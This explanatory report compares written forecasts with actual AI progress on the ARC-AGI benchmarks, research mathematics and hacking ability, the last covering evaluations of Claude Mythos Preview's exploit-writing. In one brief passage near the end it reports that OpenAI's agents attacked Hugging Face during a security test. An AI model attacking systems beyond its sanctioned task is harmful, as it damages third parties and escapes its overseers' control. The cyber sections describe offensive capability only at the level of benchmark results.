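Chollet called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that all intuitions about AI would need updating. Kamradt said on the livestream that he had to change his worldview a little. Their surprise is believable because they had seen thousands of attempts on the test and had no commercial reason to flatter OpenAI. But they did not train o3, so this is not a case of a model surprising its developers.

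Chollet had been right that training larger language models would not be enough to solve the test. The foundation wrote in 2026 that base models still did poorly on it. Chollet had also expected progress to come from combining language models with a search for the right program. He interpreted o3 as a form of this, in which the model searches through possible chains of thought, though he said this was speculation. Nat McAleese of OpenAI described o1, the predecessor, as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning. He said that o3 came from scaling up the same training, a method OpenAI had announced three months before o3.

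McAleese also gave the clearest statement of surprise from inside OpenAI, but it was about programming. On the day of the announcement in December 2024, he posted that he had not expected a model to be rated above Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, in programming contests so soon. A dramatic account of progress suited his employer that day, though he did name a specific milestone.

His colleague Noam Brown expected the improvement from o1 to o3 to continue, and thought people were reading too much into the ARC score. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have published a forecast of that score. It is unclear from the staff's public comments whether the result surprised them or whether the company had watched the score rise for months.

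### "A benchmark that we've been targeting"

Speakers on the livestream gave conflicting accounts of whether OpenAI had set out to do well on ARC. In Coconote's automatic transcript, *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, one of OpenAI's presenters calls ARC "a benchmark that we've been targeting" and says it had been on their minds for a very long time. Another speaker, whom listeners identified as the chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly added that the company had not done specific work on it. The transcript is garbled at this point and doesn't label the speakers.

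Rythm Garg, an OpenAI researcher, then wrote that the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the team had done no extra fine-tuning for the test. Emmett Shear, a technology executive, asked whether the team had been thinking about ARC-like problems when it designed and trained o3. Garg replied that the team "wasn't thinking about arc" and treated the benchmark as one of many useful tests.

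These statements can all be true if "targeting" meant that OpenAI measured its models on ARC and hoped to do well. Garg's answer is harder to reconcile with the 300 training puzzles, because somebody had to decide to include them. Using exactly 75% of a set suggests that someone kept the rest to check progress. That would be ordinary practice for a company training on many kinds of problems with checkable answers, and would not require a special ARC project.

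The answer affects whether the score surprised OpenAI's own team. If the high score was a by-product of general training, the team could have learned about it only by running the test. If OpenAI had been training and testing on the puzzles throughout, the team would have expected the score while outsiders still knew only of the 5% result.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It keeps the coloured grids, but its puzzles combine several rules or require many steps in sequence, and ARC Prize tried to exclude puzzles that brute-force search could solve. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle. People solved about two-thirds of the test grids they attempted.

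Chollet wrote in December 2024 that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30% even at high compute. The released o3 scored 3%, so he was right, though OpenAI had changed the model by then and he had already seen some early results when he wrote. He also predicted that the cost of such abilities would fall enough to compete with human work fairly soon. By December 2025, ARC Prize had reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $2.20 per puzzle, less than half what ARC Prize had paid people for the easier puzzles. No lab seems to have published a forecast for ARC-AGI-2.

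The third version, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, uses games instead of still grids. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing the number of actions $a$ that the AI took with a human baseline $h$:

$$S = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}.$$

An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person therefore scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one-fifteenth of the total, so a model that matched people on the first level of every such game and failed the rest would score 6.7%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

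The next table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* page with figures from its other reports. The November scores on the standard setup come from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. The adapted setup uses memory features provided by the model's developer.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (released version) | 53.0% | 3.0% | – | – |
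| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

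Models went from 3% to over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in about 14 months, and from 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. ARC-AGI-3's squared score exaggerates the rise, because a model that solves games slowly gets almost no points. The human baseline comes from people who finished the level, so a saturated score doesn't mean that most people would do as well. OpenAI estimated from game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

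### Forgetting the game after every move

ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games they solved. On the adapted setup, however, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reported its expectation only after this result, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September. But the scoring rule published at launch is good evidence that ARC Prize had held this expectation from the start, since the test was built around counting actions.

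OpenAI, by contrast, was surprised by a low score. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders write that OpenAI was "puzzled" when GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8%, because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. They found that the official setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves from the record once it grew too long.

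They turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used one-sixth as many output tokens. Its weights were the same, so the lower score was a failure of elicitation. In this case, the developers knew of settings that the testers had not used.

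ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes scores both with and without those settings. At launch, the foundation had predicted that 2026 would bring significant progress in the software around models and that the best general ideas would end up inside the developers' own systems, a forecast that proved largely accurate.

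Comparing GPT-6's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8% makes progress look more sudden than it was, because the two scores come from different setups. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that OpenAI launched GPT-6 with the 99.9% score, while the same model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's software. On that standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, which is still a very large improvement.

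### General ability or aimed training?

The foundation believes that developers' models trained on a dense sample of ARC-like puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally". A developer could ask a model to invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, train on the reasoning behind the solutions that a checker confirms, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, even a private one may closely resemble something the model has seen.

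The evidence offered that Google trained on millions of imitation ARC puzzles is thin. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained only numbers, but in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the correct ARC colour code. This shows that the model had learned about ARC, but it could have picked up the code from the many web pages that discuss the test.

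ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the model at 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, about four times the previous record. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public. Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Anthropic could not have copied, is a better test of whether the gain came from training aimed at the benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game built on common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

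Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games. Kamradt answered that one weak game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 probably improved at unfamiliar games in general, and more at games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic has not explained the gain.

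The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives some reason to doubt that narrow preparation alone could produce the highest scores. ARC Prize hired researchers to write software tailored to three public games, then tested it on the others. With one such package, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another. The foundation also deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on private games, so it could not have relied on strategies for particular public ones. Training on thousands of varied imitation games could still have helped, and ARC Prize names this as a risk.

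The scores of GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 also show that the three tests don't measure a single general ability equally well. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Opus 5 scored 90.4% and 30.2%. The official setup seems to have handicapped OpenAI's model more, which may explain some of the gap between the models on ARC-AGI-3. The rest must come from differences in what the two companies trained their models to do.

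For o3, the evidence favours a general gain in ability, with the 300 puzzles and heavy spending on attempts adding to it. By 2026, the formats were public and every major lab was training on checkable problems, so training aimed at the benchmarks probably explains a larger share of the rise. Only the labs could say how much, because they know which puzzles and games they trained on. A score that looks like a sudden new ability to a test's makers may be what the developers expected after months of work.

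## Mathematics: written forecasts against results, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, professional forecasters, mathematicians and a few people who later built the systems have written down dates, scores and probabilities for AI progress in mathematics. Most expected slower progress than occurred. Forecasts are much better documented here than for o3 on ARC puzzles, where OpenAI's researchers left almost no record of the score they expected.

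The oldest of these forecasts concern MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems, each with one correct final answer. When MATH came out in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 7% of the problems. A PhD student at Berkeley solved about 75%, and a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad about 90%. Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, commissioned forecasters on the site Hypermind to predict the best score any model would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years.

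The Olympiad gives the world's best high-school students six problems over two days and asks for full proofs. In November 2021 Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and pioneered training AI from human feedback, argued with Yudkowsky about whether an AI would win gold by 2025. Christiano recorded their odds in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts from a 2022 contest in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) answered similar questions.

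The hardest targets were the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem* transcribes a podcast in which the founders of Harmonic, which builds AI for computer-checked proofs, guessed some dates. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed a panel of experts, and the forecasting site Metaculus collected estimates from 17 users in *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes two later forecasts, one from superforecasters and one from Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA.

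| Forecast | Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score, June 2022 | Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best MATH score, June 2025 | Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | 52% | about 95% by September 2024 |
| Best MATH score, July 2025 | Alexander Wei, 2021 (recalled in 2025) | 30% | about 95% by September 2024 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky, 2021 | at least 16% | July 2025 |
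| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano, 2021 | under 8% | July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Experts, 2022 | 8.6% | July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | July 2025 |
| Hardest Olympiad problem by 2025 | Christiano, 2021 | 4% | did not happen |
| Olympiad gold | Harmonic's founders, about 2024 | 2024 or 2025 | July 2025 |
| Navier–Stokes problem | Harmonic's founders, about 2024 | perhaps 2026 | September 2026 |
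| Riemann hypothesis | Harmonic's founders, about 2024 | perhaps 2029 | November 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem or helps substantially | Expert panel, 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 | September 2026 |
| AI alone solves one, in a peer-reviewed journal | Metaculus users, June 2026 | median December 2035 | agents solved one in September 2026 |
| Another Millennium problem falls in 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 | 10% | November 2026 |
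| AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Tao, 2026 | 2050 | November 2026 |

### Three years early on MATH

Google published Minerva, a language model for quantitative problems, at the end of June 2022, just in time for the first deadline. It scored 50.3%, which was 38 points above the Hypermind forecast for that month and almost exactly the forecast for 2025. *AI's bewildering rate of change* cites the gap to reassure readers who feel bewildered. One participant complained that Hypermind's software had prevented forecasters from entering a wide enough range, but thought it 90% likely that the result would have exceeded a wider range too.

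Steinhardt had expected even less. In August 2021 he wrote that he was still surprised that the forecasters predicted 52% for 2025 when the best score so far was 7%. He wasn't sure that the top of his own range would have included 50%, though he assumed the forecasters were right.

In July 2025, Alexander Wei announced that a model his team at OpenAI had built had reached Olympiad gold. He recalled that in 2021 Steinhardt, then his PhD advisor, had asked him to forecast progress to July 2025. He had predicted 30% on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic. (Jason Wei, who led the chain-of-thought study, is a different person.)

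Wei's figure is probably about right, because Steinhardt's comments from August 2021, an earlier record from the same research group, express a similar disbelief. However, nobody seems to have published the 2021 forecast, and a low number makes a better story in a post announcing a success. The figure is evidence of what a future developer expected as a student, four years ahead, but not of what his team expected of the model they were training in 2025.

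Steinhardt's next forecast was much more accurate. In July 2022, knowing Minerva's score, his research group spent an hour discussing what the best models would score a year later. The actual MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored about 95%, already above the 80% forecast for 2028 in Steinhardt's 2021 post.

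In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), Metaculus users' final forecast for the top score by 2025 was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. But the question stayed open until 1 January 2025, more than three months after o1 was announced, so by the end users were mostly repeating a published score.

### Olympiad gold, by a thin margin

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems. OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access. Three former medallists independently marked its proofs and agreed on a score of 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold.

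Yudkowsky gave the outcome a 16% chance, about seven times the superforecasters' 2.3%, which counts seriously against the superforecasters. His probability was only about twice Christiano's, so the result does little to settle the larger disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano about how abruptly AI will progress.

The medal also depended on which problems the organisers chose. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, notes that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. If one of the five had been as hard as the sixth, both companies would have missed gold and everyone who bet against it would have looked right for another year. The tournament's predicted dates are harder to excuse, since the median superforecaster expected a gold medal in 2035 and the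 median expert in 2030, and Google's AlphaProof and a companion system came within one point of gold in 2024.

In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the interviewer recalls that an IMO medal was already a goal on the slides when Altman pitched OpenAI to investors in 2021. A small team won it after about two months of work. Noam Brown, a member of the team, wrote on the day of the announcement that the result had surprised many researchers at OpenAI. He had an interest in making the achievement look remarkable, but his claim is plausible, because a two-month project by a few people could easily surprise the rest of a large company.

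No system solved the hardest problem of 2025, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. The same forecast would have been wrong if it had run a year longer. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100% on that year's contest.

### From contest problems to Millennium problems

At the start of 2026 OpenAI was cautious about research mathematics. Some of its executives had deleted posts falsely claiming that GPT-5 had solved open problems. The Decoder reported in January that Kevin Weil, who leads the company's science team, had told an interviewer he expected significant progress in 2026 and more humility. Tao estimated then that AI could solve one or two percent of open problems with minimal human help.

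Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, told Epoch AI early in 2026 that the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as the easier Olympiad problems. He thought AI might resolve "mildly interesting" conjectures within the next year. His timing was right, but he greatly underestimated how important the conjectures would be. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs in a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 (Fortune, 2026).

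OpenAI held a summit on the future of mathematics in August. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, writes that participants took it as given that AI will become "robustly superhuman" at the subject. They adopted this undated premise to keep the discussion productive, so it isn't a forecast. Still, a company wouldn't choose that premise if it thought such an outcome very unlikely.

Less than a month later OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. It can. The company's account, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), gives unusually exact dates:

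| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | It hears a rumour that others have solved two Millennium problems, and sets agents to work on all the open ones |
| Over the next days | Nearly 100 agents settle a related "easier" question, about the Euler equations, in about 50 hours |
| 5 September | A group of about 10,000 agents solves Navier–Stokes, 88 hours after the start |
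| 6 September | The team finishes checking the proof by computer |

The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. OpenAI writes that the agents "surprised us" by showing that such a fluid can break down even with no outside force acting on it. This is the clearest statement of developer surprise in the mathematical record. It comes from a company announcement, where surprise is easy to claim, but OpenAI's next decision supports it. The company had spread its agents over many problems, and after the Euler result it decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising and moved agents there from the other Millennium problems.

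An AI system took this step surprisingly soon, though mathematicians already knew it came next. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, published about three months earlier, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the natural path to Navier–Stokes went through Euler.

Brown gave a long interview the following week (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*). Its headline quotation is "We never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI." Brown is admitting an earlier misjudgement, though it may not have been about mathematics, since the interview ranged well beyond the subject.

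On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases. It later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. The full solutions come to about 6% of the problems tried. Leech and colleagues describe these as major open problems, so the result compares well with Tao's one or two percent in January. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of half of another Millennium problem, showing that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

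The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the interesting points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. If true, it limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. Around August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had made an advance on the distribution of primes. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself. OpenAI's October release included a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. One mathematician quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) said that a human who had done this would get an instant Fields Medal, the field's best-known prize.

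On 20 November Alpöge published a full proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. By the next day other mathematicians had confirmed it with several independent checking programs. There is no readable version yet. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to write one passed 250,000 pages.

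Anthropic's staff seem to have published no forecast for the Riemann hypothesis, so it is hard to say whether the proof surprised them. Tao guessed a date 24 years too late. He had been closer in March, when he argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that partnerships between people and AI would dominate mathematics for a lot longer, since the proof came from such a partnership.

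### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Harmonic's founders predicted their own Olympiad win a year too early, guessing "maybe 2024". Their date for Navier–Stokes was exactly right, and their date for Riemann was three years too late. They build mathematical AI and did better than any of the panels, though they also had a company to promote. The transcript of their guesses is rough (it renders Navier–Stokes as "Not via Stokes") and doesn't show who said what, and the tone is joking.

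In September Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that OpenAI was near a second success, apparently on the Hodge conjecture, a question in geometry. In late November OpenAI had only partial results on the conjecture. Before October the company had also announced a 45% success rate on open problems. Even a generous count puts the rate for the October release at 9%. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, but a reader who took the earlier rate as a forecast would have expected about 1,800 solutions in the October release.

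### Why most forecasts were slow

When the Hypermind forecasters made their predictions, the published MATH results came from GPT-2 with fine-tuning and from GPT-3 answering directly. Google built Minerva from PaLM, which scored 8.8%, close to the scores the forecasters were extrapolating from. Google trained it further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers and had it write out its working, which raised the score to 33.6%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 50.3%. Users had been getting GPT-3 to show its working since July 2020, a year before the forecasts, but no published score reflected it.

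Steinhardt's good forecast for 2023 covered a year in which developers mostly refined the methods Minerva had used. Reasoning models then changed the methods again. The Decoder reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI recalled a conference about 18 months earlier where 80% of the mathematicians in the room thought scaled-up language models could not solve open research problems. They may have been right that scale alone would not be enough. Bubeck himself had been impressed, only four years before he spoke, that Minerva could draw a line through points on a graph.

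Forecasters also had to guess how much computation a company would use on a single problem. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion output tokens. Patel calculates that a person thinking full-time would need 4,000 years to match that. By Leech and colleagues' rough estimate, an average October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, so Navier–Stokes took at least 6,500 times as many. Someone who knew exactly how good OpenAI's model was would still have missed the date without knowing that the company would commit 10,000 agents to one question, or that it would start because of a rumour. The rumour was an exaggerated account of work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem. Developers can't forecast very well at this scale either. Brown told Patel that OpenAI doesn't have "very good science" on how results improve with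 so many agents.

Third, forecasters underrated how well mathematics suits reinforcement learning, since a computer can grade the answers and, with Lean, whole proofs. Patel (2026), an outside observer who trains no models, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. It is too early to check either forecast. He gives the rapid growth of AI ability in mathematics as an important reason for the change, because he thinks AI research also consists largely of well-defined problems with checkable results.

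The argument from checkable answers needs some qualification, because OpenAI's Olympiad team told Sequoia that they had used reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify and had not relied on formal proof-checking. Their model wrote its proofs in ordinary language for people to mark. A forecaster who expected gold only after someone had built a good enough checking system would therefore have been wrong about what gold required.

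Patel also says that AI's progress has favoured the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples. The Erdős disproof and the Navier–Stokes breakdown fit this description. But Leech and colleagues found that 78 of the 372 October results (21%) were counterexamples, and most of the others proved or disproved general statements.

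## Hacking ability in the models of 2026

As in mathematics, it is easy to check whether an attempt to break into software has worked, which matters for training. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. It decided against a general release and gave access to more than 50 organisations that build or maintain important software.

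The announcement combined two skills, finding vulnerabilities (flaws that someone could misuse) and writing exploits (code that misuses those flaws, for example to run commands on another person's computer). Defenders have to find flaws to fix them, but exploits are mainly useful to attackers.

### The jump over the previous model

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They called its hacking skills a "downstream consequence" of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they said also made the model better at fixing flaws. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the same explanation.

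Anthropic's most striking comparison used the web browser Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs the code on web pages, and Mozilla had since fixed them. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a test in which Anthropic gave each model the old version of that part and 50 types of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered. To succeed, the model had to turn a crash into an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Each model got five attempts at each type of crash, 250 in all. Anthropic left out the browser's outer defences, so a success would not have been enough to attack an ordinary user.

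Opus 4.6 had earlier produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181, a success rate of 72% if they all came from 250 attempts. But almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. When Anthropic removed the two most-used flaws, Mythos Preview still did best, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, scored higher than before. Anthropic guesses that Sonnet had been picking the two most promising flaws and failing to exploit them, then did better once it had to try others.

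In another test, Anthropic ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash in each run from 1 (basic) to 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs, or about one attempt in 700.

A model may have read about flaws that people have already fixed, so Carlini and colleagues also had Mythos Preview look for unknown ones. It found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Over 99% of the flaws it found had not yet been fixed, so the team could not publish the details. For some of them it published cryptographic hashes, which will let readers confirm later that Anthropic had the details in April.

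### Results from outside evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

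In *ExploitGym* (2026), a test that academics built with help from researchers at the AI companies, a model gets a known flaw and must write a working exploit for it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran its own models on the test. The next table also includes CyberGym, an older benchmark in which a model only has to reproduce a known flaw from a description.

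| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| AISI network attack, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| AISI network attack, completed in 10 tries | 0 | 3 |
| ExploitGym, exploits of the intended flaw out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| Firefox, working exploits | 2 | 181 |

The gap is widest on tasks that require a whole sequence of correct steps. In AISI's simulation, the average number of steps completed rose by 38%, while the share of attempts that completed the attack rose from zero to three in ten. All-or-nothing scoring can make progress look sudden, as it did with arithmetic, so Opus 4.6 may already have been able to do most of the individual steps.

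Scoring doesn't explain everything. *ExploitBench* (2026) gives partial credit, checking 16 separate abilities on 41 past flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome. Mythos Preview took full control in 21 cases, and no other model did so in the same setup. ExploitBench combines the best results from several tries, so it measures what a model can do at its best, not how reliably.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. AI Impacts wouldn't count seven months as even a moderate discontinuity, because its threshold is ten years, but the trend was already very steep. The headline scores on ExploitGym, which count only exploits of the intended flaw, were 157 for Mythos Preview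 and 120 for GPT-5.5. Counting successes by any route, the two models were closer, at 226 and about 210.

Mythos Preview was clearly a leap in writing exploits, but Epoch AI is much less sure that it was one in finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at 262% above their 2025 rate, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the surge may partly reflect how hard people were looking. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools.

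AISI had said that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, because its simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model had also failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial site. A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in training. It finished the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 tries and the company network in 6 of 10, as ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using this stronger version since April, so AISI's first results had understated what the model in use could do.

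### What Anthropic expected

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) called the moment an inflection point and said that progress "could become quite fast". The company released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, and the model's system card is the best evidence of what Anthropic expected before Mythos Preview. The card reported that Opus 4.6 scored so high on Anthropic's existing hacking tests that they could no longer track progress. Anthropic had expected this on one benchmark and thought scores on others would rise quickly too, but its internal testing also found "signs of capabilities we expected to appear further in the future".

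Anthropic clearly expresses surprise about timing in that statement, but it is writing about Opus 4.6 and doesn't name the abilities or say when it had expected them. Anthropic wrote it before Mythos Preview entered internal use on 24 February, though staff may already have seen early results from that model's training.

In March, Anthropic published its work on Firefox with Opus 4.6. InfoQ (2026) quotes its warning that the gap between models' skill at finding flaws and their skill at exploiting them was unlikely to "last very long". The gap closed within about a month. Anthropic's staff had already been using an early Mythos Preview for at least several days when the work was published, so the warning may have been partly a description of what that model could do rather than a forecast.

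Anthropic's safety policy defined no formal threshold for hacking at any level, according to the February system card, so Mythos Preview could not have crossed one ahead of schedule. The April card says the decision to withhold the model did not come from the policy's requirements. Anthropic also held a 24-hour safety review before wide internal use, for the first time, because early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities. These improvised steps suggest that the company had not planned for a model this capable so soon. It had seen the direction of progress but left no forecast of its size, and a company launching a model has reasons to describe the leap as striking.

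In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. Over a year, those rates give 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold growth. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even the faster rate. AISI doesn't train the models, so it was an outside forecaster that underestimated their progress.

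### Which parts were training targets?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. In *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, Breunig (2026) objects to coverage of the attack that leaves out the role of training. Breunig accepts that the attack was surprising but argues that developers had deliberately trained the abilities behind it. An OpenAI job listing describes training "persistent, proactive intelligence" that can operate computers and collaborate with other agents.

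The developers' statements allow a rough check of each part:

| Part of the ability | Did developers train for it? |
|---|---|
| Writing and understanding code | Yes, as a main goal |
| Working for a long time without help | Yes, according to OpenAI's and Anthropic's product announcements |
| Operating a computer | Yes, according to OpenAI's job listing |
| Coordinating with other agents | Yes, according to OpenAI on GPT-5.6 |
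| Finding and fixing flaws | Yes, at least for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Writing advanced exploits | No, according to Anthropic |

Breunig is right about most of this list, and Anthropic largely agrees, naming coding and autonomy as the causes. But according to the October 2025 post, Anthropic had also assigned a small team to make Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching flaws, while deliberately avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. In February 2026 the company said it was still improving its models' defensive skills.

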